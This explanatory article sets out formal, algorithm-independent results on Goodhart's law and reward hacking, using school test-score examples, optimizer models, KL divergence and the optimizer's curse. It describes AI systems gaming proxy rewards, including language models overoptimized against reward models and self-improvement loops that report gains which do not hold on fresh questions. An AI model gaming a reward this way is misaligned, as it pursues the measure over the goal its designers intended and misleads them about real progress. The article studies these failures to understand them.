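# Goodhart's law and reward hacking: formal results that do not depend on the learning algorithm

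## Goals, proxies and results that leave out the learning algorithm

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure of something people care about tends to track it less well once people start trying to raise the measure. Reward hacking is the same kind of failure in artificial intelligence (AI). A designer gives a system a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the system finds high-scoring behaviour that the designer did not want. Researchers have used mathematics to study when such failures occur and how bad they can get. Some results assume a particular kind of learner, such as a neural network that improves through gradient descent (a long series of small corrections to its internal numbers). Others do not depend on how the learner works, so they apply to a neural network, a hiring committee or a cattle breeder, as long as their assumptions about the goal, the measure and the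 available options hold.

### A school and its test scores

Suppose an education ministry wants children to read and calculate well. It cannot observe this across thousands of schools, so it sets a standard test and rewards schools with high scores. The goal, or true objective, is a function that scores each option, meaning each way of running a school, by how much the children learn. The proxy is what the ministry measures instead, which here is the test score. The discrepancy is an option's proxy score minus its goal score. If a school's test score corresponds to ten months of learning but its pupils have gained seven, the discrepancy is three months. The optimizer is any process that makes options with high proxy scores more likely, however it works inside. Here it includes teachers who rewrite their lessons to suit the test and officials who close the lowest-scoring schools, even if the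 closures don't change any lessons.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. People optimize M because they cannot optimize G directly. G may take too long to compute, or nobody may know how to write it down.

Texas in the 1990s comes close to the imagined case. Students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores counted in the evaluation of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on that test between 1994 and 1998 with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test that carries no rewards or penalties. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of pupils, and by 0.13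 to 0.15 on the national one. Fourth graders probably did read better in 1998 than in 1994, but the state scores exaggerated the improvement two- or threefold. The national test is also a proxy. Its content differs from the state test's, and pupils have less reason to try hard on it, although Klein and colleagues point out that low effort should be fairly constant over the years and so should not distort the gains much. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calls such gaps test score inflation and reports considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

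An older experiment helps show what the extra points consist of. Barker (2019), in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, describes a 1991 study by the education researcher Daniel Koretz in a school district that had switched from one multiple-choice test to a similar one. Third-grade mathematics scores immediately fell by half a school year. Four years later they had returned to the old level. Koretz's team then gave the discarded test to a random sample of classes, and scores on that test had dropped by half a year. Much of the apparent learning was specific to whichever test counted at the time. In a later survey in Kentucky, teachers told Koretz that they had cut back parts of the curriculum to make room for what the test covered.

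### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had begun to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of the stock of money) that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

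In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships in past data stop holding. Goodhart considers his law somewhat more general. Officials who have set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation.

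The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, the sentence concerned examination performance. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who in 1996, writing about the history of accountability, had recast Goodhart's remark as a claim that measures go bad when they become targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that the social scientist Donald Campbell arguably has priority over Goodhart, with a law about the corruption of social indicators that officials use to make decisions.

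Goodhart's version is about a statistical relationship and the later one is about the quality of a measure, so neither implies that the goal gets worse. In Texas, the goal seems to have improved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the proxy further does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades away among the top scores while the goal keeps rising.

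### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They sort such effects by mechanism, following an earlier list by Garrabrant:

- Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy is the goal plus noise, because selecting for a high noisy score also selects for favourable noise. The chosen option's goal score then tends to fall short of its proxy score.
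- Extremal Goodhart arises when the proxy tracks the goal over ordinary options but not at extreme scores. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a reliable guide to storm damage on most days and a poor one in a hurricane.
- Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy fails to move the goal, because the correlation did not run from proxy to goal. A teacher who alters the marks after the test raises the scores and teaches nobody anything.
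- Adversarial Goodhart arises when another agent, with aims of its own, takes advantage of the fact that someone relies on the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection among existing options. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial Goodhart requires a second party. In practice, these mechanisms mix. Goodhart's own monetary example seems to involve banks and markets reacting to a new policy, but part of it could be regressional. A central bank that picks the aggregate with the steadiest record is also selecting for luck, so some of that steadiness would disappear even if nobody reacted to the policy.

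Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model, sometimes a single equation, for most of the variants. These models show how each mechanism works, but they mostly do not establish how large the damage is or whether further optimization helps or hurts. That requires theorems, which use some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and probability.

### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain the basic terms with a household robot that chooses once which of three rooms to clean. The reward function gives 1 point for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen receives 1 + 3 = 4 points.

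A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Clean the attic and the kitchen" is a deterministic policy, and with three rooms there are eight deterministic policies, including the one that cleans nothing. A policy may also involve chance: the robot could toss a coin and clean the attic and kitchen on heads (4 points) but only the bedroom on tails (2 points). This policy's expected return, the average over many tosses, is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3.

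In longer tasks the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Three rewards of 1 in a row, with γ = 0.9, give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Skalse and colleagues write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Any reward function therefore orders all policies by J. When one reward function represents the goal and another the proxy, the two orders can disagree, and a policy that is higher in the proxy's order can then have a lower expected return under the goal.

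### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. What matters is how quickly values become rarer as they grow.

Adult height has a light tail. If men average 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and heights follow a normal distribution, about one man in 44 is taller than 189 cm, one in 32,000 is taller than 203 cm, and one in a billion is taller than 217 cm. Each further step of 14 cm cuts the number by a larger factor than the step before. Wealth has a heavy tail. The usual simple model of large fortunes is a power law, in which doubling the threshold always divides the number of people above it by the same factor. With an exponent of 2, that factor is four, whether the starting threshold is a million or a billion. The border between light and heavy tails is the exponential distribution, in which each fixed step cuts the number by a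 constant factor. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common than under a light tail.

The difference between light and heavy tails matters most when two quantities are added. If two strangers' heights add up to an exceptional total, both are probably tall, but if their fortunes do, one of them is probably very rich and the other ordinary. A proxy score is the sum of the goal and a discrepancy, and an extreme score can come from either part. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the discrepancy is critical here, and note that other researchers have found heavy tails throughout economics, language and networks.

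### Three ways to leave out the algorithm

Goodhart has since worked on a case where the mathematics includes the learner. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data using penalized regression, a method that keeps the weights in the formula small. The statistician publishes the formula, and people then alter their own data, at a cost, to get a better prediction. If the cost of an alteration grows with the square of its size, and is the same for every item of data, the predictions are too high by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A statistician who knows the costs can calculate this error in advance and subtract it. The result is exact, but it depends on the form of the formula, so a different kind of learner would need a new calculation.

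One way to avoid this dependence is to compare two objectives over a set of policies without mentioning an optimizer. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose the robot's owner values all three rooms equally, at 1 point each, while the proxy rewards only the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers its score on the goal from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between the eight deterministic policies raises one score and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues make "no assumptions about the path through policy space" because, they argue, current training methods are poorly understood and often end in mediocre policies. Majka and El-Mhamdi still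 class this as work on reinforcement learning, which is fair because it studies policies in a decision process, whatever method produces them.

A proof that two reward functions are unhackable is therefore a strong guarantee, because it holds for any learner that stays within the set of policies in question. A proof that they are hackable is much weaker. It shows that some switch between policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but not whether a given learner would make that switch or how much the owner would lose by it.

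El-Mhamdi and Hoang use conditioning instead. They take all options whose proxy score lies in the top fraction α, regardless of how anyone might have found them, and study the goal among those options as α shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi do the same with a threshold m that rises without limit, and call the approach "mechanism agnostic". In the school example, this means asking how much children learn, on average, in the schools with the top one per cent of scores. The answer depends on the base distribution, which is how common each option was before any optimization, and the learning algorithm can affect that distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow it to consist of neural networks already trained for some 100,000 steps, and a different training method would produce different networks.

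Conditioning also keeps the high-scoring options in their original proportions, but a real search may change those proportions. Suppose few of the schools now at the top cheat, but cheating is the quickest way to get there. A school under sudden pressure may then be far more likely to cheat than the existing top schools were, so an average over those schools would be a poor predictor of its behaviour.

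*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the optimizer, a robot, "as a black box" that changes the world continuously through feasible states. The only condition for its success is that the proxy score eventually reaches or approaches the highest available value, or grows without bound if there is no highest value. This is the argmax idealization, named after the mathematical symbol for the option with the highest score. Conclusions that follow from it hold whatever route the robot takes and however long it takes.

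The result assumes that the proxy approaches its maximum, so it doesn't cover what happens earlier. In one of the paper's examples, a designer of a recommendation system cares about four things and puts two of them in the proxy. The designer's utility first rises, then levels off and falls. A bounded learner, which has limited search and improves its score by heuristics, might run out of improvements while utility was still rising, and the assumption would not hold for it.

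## How the theorems represent a strong optimizer

A theorem that leaves out the learning algorithm usually replaces it with a simple rule that shifts probability in the base distribution towards options with high proxy scores. There are several such rules, and they can lead to different conclusions about what happens to the goal. In the formulas below, Q(x) is the probability of option x under the base distribution, P(x) is its probability after optimization, and M(x) is its proxy score.

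### Exact maximization and gentler rules

Under exact maximization, the optimizer takes the option with the highest M(x). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use this rule to represent a very capable AI agent. Their agent also knows how its environment works, so they assume perfect knowledge as well as perfect search. If several options tie for the highest score, the rule does not determine which one the agent takes, and the tied options may differ greatly on the goal. To break ties, they number the possible results in advance and give the agent the lowest-numbered result among those tied.

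Conditioning keeps only the options whose scores reach some threshold. If these options have total probability q under the base distribution Q, each now has probability P(x) = Q(x)/q. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also uses this rule to model strong optimization pressure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggests that it could describe a satisficing agent, which picks at random among the actions it finds acceptable.

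Best-of-n sampling draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers do this with language models: they generate, say, 16 answers to a question, score each with a model trained to predict human preferences, and show the user the winner. For a finite list of options with distinct scores, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting probabilities:

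P(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

Here F(x) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The powers appear because the best of n draws scores no higher than x only if all n do.

Exponential reweighting, also known as the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each option's base probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

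P(x) = Q(x)e^(kM(x)) / Σ Q(y)e^(kM(y))

The sum runs over all options y. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring options. If one option outscores another by one point, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^k. The result therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n and conditioning on a top fraction use only the ranking.

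### Strength as distance from the base distribution

The rules have different dials (a fraction, a number of draws, a weight k), so comparing them requires a common scale. The most widely used is KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has been done. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

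Conditioning is the easiest case. Each surviving option becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/q). This is 0.69 nats when keeping the top half and 2.77 nats when keeping the top sixteenth. For exact maximization, the divergence is log(1/Q(x*)), where x* is the winning option. This is 13.8 nats if x* had a one-in-a-million probability under Q, and infinite if the options form a continuum in which each has probability zero.

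The number of nats needed to select scores above a threshold depends on the tail of the base distribution. With the normal distribution of heights described earlier, selecting men above 189 cm takes about 3.8 nats, above 203 cm about 10.4, and above 217 cm about 20.7. For fortunes that follow a power law with exponent 2, each doubling of the threshold adds 1.39 nats, however high the threshold already is.

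Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the base distribution. For n = 16 this bound is 1.84 nats, compared with 2.77 for keeping only the top sixteenth of the distribution. Best-of-16 diverges less because all 16 draws miss the top sixteenth about 36% of the time, and it then returns a sample from below that threshold.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They show how loose the bound can be using an example with two equally likely options, one good and one bad. However many draws the optimizer makes, it can at most pick the good option every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly right when every option is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Mroueh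 (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two options share one.

The KL divergence from best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so applying a lot of optimization this way takes many draws. OpenAI points out that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws.

A theorem can also leave the rule open and limit how far P moves from Q, so that P may be any distribution with D(P‖Q) ≤ Δ. Such a theorem covers every process that stays within the limit, which makes it useful for guarantees. Exponential reweighting, with k chosen so that D(P‖Q) = Δ, gives the highest average proxy score the limit allows. The same formula also maximizes the average proxy score minus D(P‖Q)/k. A larger k therefore means a smaller penalty for moving away from the base distribution, and Marklund and colleagues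 interpret a weight of this kind as "optimization pressure". On its own, k is a poor measure of strength because it depends on the units of the score. If a ministry reports test results out of 1,000 instead of 100, the same k produces a far larger shift.

KL divergence belongs to a family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which differ in how much weight they give to the options whose probability has grown most. The measure at the far end of the family depends only on the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x). Keeping the top sixteenth multiplies the probability of each option kept by 16, so its divergence is log 16 = 2.77 nats on every measure in the family. With continuous scores, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats but a divergence of 2.77 nats at the far end, because it makes the very best options almost 16 times as likely. Best-of-16 is therefore the weaker optimizer by KL divergence, but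 the two are equally strong by the largest ratio. The choice of divergence also determines which rule is optimal. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that a KL penalty leads to exponential reweighting, whereas a penalty on the largest ratio leads to a quantilizer, which samples from a top fraction of the base distribution.

### Yudkowsky's bits

An older proposal, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), measures an optimizer by the outcome it achieves. If an unoptimized process would have done at least as well with probability r, the optimization power is log₂(1/r) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so r = ¼ and the power is 2 bits.

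"Good" here means ranked high by the optimizer's own preferences. A system trained on a proxy ranks outcomes by the proxy, so a large number of bits is not evidence that the outcome is better as measured by the goal.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends the measure from outcomes to actions by averaging over each action's possible outcomes. These averages differ from KL divergence, even in the same units. With continuous scores, keeping the top sixteenth averages 5.44 bits and best-of-16 averages 4.88. A single random draw involves no optimization and has zero KL divergence, but it averages 1.44 bits because half of all draws land in the top half by luck, and a quarter in the top quarter.

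Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Numerical utilities would capture this difference, but their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a sensible measure must not change when utilities are shifted or rescaled. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring utility from the worst possible outcome, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens then drives the measured power towards zero. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists formal requirements for a good measure and proves that no measure can satisfy them all.

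### Four ways to run a school

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose schools can operate in four ways. Test scores and actual learning are both measured in months of progress per year, and they agree except at the one school in a hundred that alters the answer sheets and teaches nothing. The last three columns show how often each rule selects each kind of school. The weight k in the Boltzmann column is 0.267, chosen to give the Boltzmann rule the same KL divergence as best-of-4.

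| | Test score (proxy) | Learning (goal) | Base | Best-of-4 | Boltzmann | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual lessons | 6 | 6 | 50% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 0% |
| More reading time | 8 | 8 | 30% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Small-group tutoring | 9 | 9 | 19% | 55.1% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Altered answer sheets | 20 | 0 | 1% | 3.9% | 22.7% | 100% |
| **Average test score** | | | 7.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 20 |
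| **Average learning** | | | 7.1 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0 |
| **KL divergence (nats)** | | | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 4.61 |
| **Average Yudkowsky bits** | | | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 |

The best-of-4 figures follow from the formula above. A single draw scores no higher than tutoring with probability 0.99 and strictly lower with probability 0.80, so best-of-4 selects tutoring with probability 0.99⁴ − 0.80⁴ = 0.551. The divergence is 0.56 nats, below the general bound of 0.64 for n = 4.

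Best-of-4 and the Boltzmann optimizer have the same KL divergence from the base distribution, yet best-of-4 raises average learning by a month and the Boltzmann optimizer lowers it by more than a month. Best-of-4 rarely samples a cheating school, because there are few of them, and a school that wins by 11 months is no more likely to be chosen than one that wins by one. Under the Boltzmann optimizer, a larger margin makes a school more likely to be chosen. If altered sheets brought a score of 10 instead of 20, the percentages in the best-of-4 column would stay the same. A Boltzmann optimizer with the same divergence would then choose cheating schools only 7% of the time, and average learning would be 7.8 months, which is better than under the base distribution.

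More optimization under one rule can also be safer than less under another. Keeping the top fifth of schools takes 1.61 nats of optimization, nearly three times as much as in either of the middle columns. But it leaves 19 tutoring schools for every cheating one, and average learning is 8.6 months.

The differences between these rules disappear as strength grows without limit. With best-of-n, average learning peaks at 8.2 months for n = 6 and has fallen to 3.3 by n = 100. In the limit, best-of-n, the Boltzmann optimizer and conditioning on an ever smaller fraction all select only altered answer sheets, so a theorem about this limit can cover many rules at once.

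### An abstract definition of an optimizer

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, state what such rules have in common. Their optimizer is a function that takes a power k ≥ 0, a target to be optimized and a base distribution in which no part of the world is ruled out. It returns a new distribution over states of the world. It must have four properties:

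1. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged.
2. As k rises, the average target value never falls.
3. For any level below the highest available target value, the probability of exceeding that level approaches 1 as k grows without limit.
4. The average target value approaches the highest available value as k grows without limit.

The Boltzmann optimizer on a finite set of states satisfies the definition, as does a rule that puts all probability on one top-scoring state as soon as k exceeds zero. Best-of-n also satisfies it when there are finitely many options and k counts the draws beyond the first. The same k can mean different amounts of optimization under different rules. At k = 1, the second rule already maximizes perfectly, while best-of-n has made only two draws. The definition therefore supports conclusions about the limit as k grows, such as Cross and colleagues' existence theorems on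 accurate proxies that lead to disaster, but none about a given amount of optimization.

Properties 3 and 4 are equivalent for a bounded target. Suppose the target ranges from 0 to 1. If nearly all the probability is on states worth more than 0.99, the rest can lower the average only slightly, because no state is worth less than 0. So property 3 implies property 4. Conversely, suppose the average is 0.99. States worth 0.9 or less fall at least 0.1 short of the maximum, and no state exceeds the maximum to compensate, so their total probability is at most 10%. This bound approaches 0 as the average approaches 1, so property 4 implies property 3.

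If values are unbounded, either property can hold without the other. With no upper limit, an optimizer could put probability 1/k on a state worth k² and the rest on states worth nothing. As k grows, the average, which is k, rises without limit, but the outcome is almost certain to be worthless. With no lower limit, an optimizer could put probability 1/k on a state worth −k and the rest on a state worth 1, the maximum. As k grows, almost all the probability is on the best state, but the average is −1/k, which approaches 0 rather than 1. To exclude such cases, Cross and colleagues require both properties, though they note that philosophers disagree about whether the first gamble is a mistake. All their theorems concern bounded values.

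The definition also excludes many ordinary learners. A training run whose average score dips before it recovers violates property 2. Best-of-16 with n fixed at 16 never approaches the maximum, however often someone repeats it. A search that stalls at a local peak, an option better than all its neighbours but not the best overall, violates properties 3 and 4. For example, a school that changes one thing at a time and keeps only changes that raise its score might move from its usual lessons to more reading time and then to tutoring. If altering a few answer sheets didn't raise the score further and only wholesale cheating did, the school would stop at tutoring, with nine months of learning, however long the search went on. Every optimizer that meets the definition would end up with altered answer sheets and no learning.

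## Choosing the highest noisy score (regressional Goodhart)

A proxy can mislead even when nobody cheats and the test is not biased towards any school. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus noise independent of the goal, M = G + ξ. A school may score well because its children learned a lot or because that year's questions happened to suit them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of their variants because it occurs with every inexact measure.

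### How much of a high score is luck

If goal and noise both follow normal distributions and both average zero, the expected goal of an option with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The fraction is the goal's share of the variance in scores, also called the reliability of the score and written λ. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) gives a short derivation. With normal distributions, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line, βM. Since M is G plus independent noise, the average of G × M equals the average of G², which is Var(G). The average of G × M also equals the average of βM × M, which is β(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), so β = λ.

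Suppose a ministry tests 100 schools. Learning and test noise each have a standard deviation of one month across the schools, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top school's score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 months above the mean. Half of the variance in scores is noise, so that school's expected learning is only half as far above the mean, at 1.77 months.

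The winner is still the best choice because expected learning rises with the score. The runner-up averages about 1.52 months, and a school picked at random averages zero. Testing more schools raises both the winner's expected learning and the expected disappointment.

| Schools tested | Winner's score | Winner's learning | Learning at the truly best school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
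| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Better measurement reduces the gap. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the winner's average overestimate as √(Var(ξ)(1 − λ)) times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, where N is the number of options. If the ministry averaged four independent tests, the noise variance would fall to a quarter and λ would rise to 0.8. The winner of 100 would then score 2.80 on average, of which 2.24 would be real. Averaging does not remove errors that the measurements share. Arbuzov calculates that a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

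### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same disappointment in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over repeated analyses, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. If every option is worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

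The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the analysts pick the best option 73% of the time.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has a proof that needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Since G(b) is at least G(a), and M(a) is at least M(b),

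M(a) − G(a) ≥ M(a) − G(b) ≥ M(b) − G(b)

The identity of b does not depend on the scores, so its discrepancy averages zero. The winner's discrepancy is never smaller than b's, so it averages at least zero. The average can be exactly zero when errors are correlated. For example, if every estimate has the same error, that error does not affect which estimate is highest.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is the optimistic forecast and that the decision may still be good. A ministry that budgets for 3.55 months of improvement has chosen the right school but expects too much improvement from it.

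The effect can be large in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, a Gaussian model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points. The observed average was 9.1, although the prediction was off by several points in individual settings.

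### When shrinkage changes the choice

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which analysts start with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. They then replace each estimate with the expected true value given all the estimates. In the school example, this halves every score and reduces the winner's from 3.55 to 1.77, an accurate forecast of its true value. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the prior average.

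Shrinking the estimates removes the disappointment because a shrunken estimate is right on average across all schools with the same scores, whereas an ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average across repeated tests of the same school. The ministry chooses a school using only the scores, which the shrunken estimate already takes into account, so the forecast is correct on average whichever school it picks.

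This holds only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get the probabilities. If the ministry mistakenly thought that learning varied between schools by two months rather than one, it would use λ = 0.8 and expect 2.84 months from the winner, but it would still get 1.77.

When all options have the same prior and the same amount of independent noise, shrinkage multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the choice when options differ in noise. Suppose there are two schools, with the same prior as before:

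- The larger school scores 2, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Its reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = ½, so its expected learning is 1.0.
- The smaller school scores 6. It has few pupils, so its noise has a standard deviation of 3. Its reliability is 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10, and its expected learning is 0.6.

The smaller school scores three times as high, but the larger one is the better choice. Neyman describes the same problem in a government programme that tests 2,000 health treatments, half in trials whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 and half in trials where it is 3. The ten treatments with the highest raw scores would almost certainly all come from the noisier trials and have an average benefit of about 0.8. The ten with the highest shrunken scores would come from the more precise trials and have an average benefit of about 1.9. Ranking by raw score loses more than half of the benefit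 that ranking by shrunken score would give, although the chosen treatments are still better than average.

Different priors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two schools have equally noisy tests with λ = ½, but one belongs to a group that averages 0 and the other to a group that averages 1. A score of 2.6 in the first group implies expected learning of 1.3. A score of 2 in the second implies 1 + ½ × (2 − 1) = 1.5.

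### A bound for any way of choosing

The results so far mostly concern an optimizer that takes the highest score. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, limit the overestimate for every way of choosing. They had in mind data analysts who try many analyses and report the most interesting one. Let T be the option that someone chooses, and ξ_T the noise in its score. With the true values held fixed,

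|E[ξ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T; ξ))

The noise must be sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that E[e^(tξ)] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2) for every number t. Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mutual information I(T; ξ) measures how strongly the choice and the noise in all the scores depend on each other. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent.

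For each option, the proof compares the overall distribution of the noise in its score with the distribution when that option is chosen. If their means differ by Δ, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that the KL divergence between them is at least Δ²/(2σ²). The average of these divergences, weighted by how often each option is chosen, is at most I(T; ξ). The same weighted average of Δ² is therefore at most 2σ²I(T; ξ), and taking the square root gives the bound.

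If a ministry chooses a school before the test, the mutual information is zero and there is no selection bias. If it picks the highest of 100 equally good schools, the mutual information is log 100 = 4.61 nats. The bound is 3.03σ, and the actual overestimate is 2.51σ for normal noise. If it picks at random from the top ten, the mutual information falls to log 10 = 2.30 nats and the bound to 2.15σ. When one school is far better than the others, the noise rarely affects which school is chosen, so both the mutual information and the bias are small.

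The bound applies to any learner because a choice cannot contain more information about the noise than the learner received. For example, if a learner gets only ten yes-or-no answers about the scores, these carry at most 10 × log 2 = 6.93 nats, so the average overestimate is at most 3.72σ, whether the learner has a hundred options or a billion.

A learner that keeps querying the same data can accumulate information about it. Russo and Zou show that adding noise to each answer slows this down. In their Gaussian model, the error after k adaptive questions grows at most in proportion to the fourth root of k with added noise, but can grow with the square root of k when the answers are exact.

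Large mutual information doesn't prove bias. If an official uses the last digits of one school's score to pick at random among the others, the choice depends heavily on the noise in that score but does not favour schools whose scores were lucky. The bound covers only noise that would average out over repeated tests, so it does not limit the 20-month discrepancy at the school with altered answer sheets, which is systematic.

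A similar argument limits how much the goal can increase. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assume that a language model's possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and that the starting policy has no information about these rewards. They prove that any policy whose average KL divergence from the start is at most K nats can raise the expected true reward by at most σ√(2K). For 10 nats, that is 4.47σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons between answers faces a second limit, which grows only with the square root of log M, so beyond some point, moving further from the starting policy cannot help without more data.

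### Overestimation without harm

In the Gaussian model, stronger selection always raises the expected goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this fact to interpret an experiment in which a large reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against these proxies. The large model's score for the answers first rose, then fell. Gaussian noise independent of the goal cannot produce this fall, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was present. Heavy-tailed noise can behave differently from Gaussian noise.

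Even with normally distributed noise, selection can do harm if the winner replaces something better than the typical candidate. Hu and Tang analyse a loop in which every proposed change makes a system worse by the same amount. If the true effect is −1 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of single proposals look like improvements, and their average apparent gain is 0.53. If the loop accepts these proposals and uses fresh test questions each time, the system gets steadily worse while the loop reports progress.

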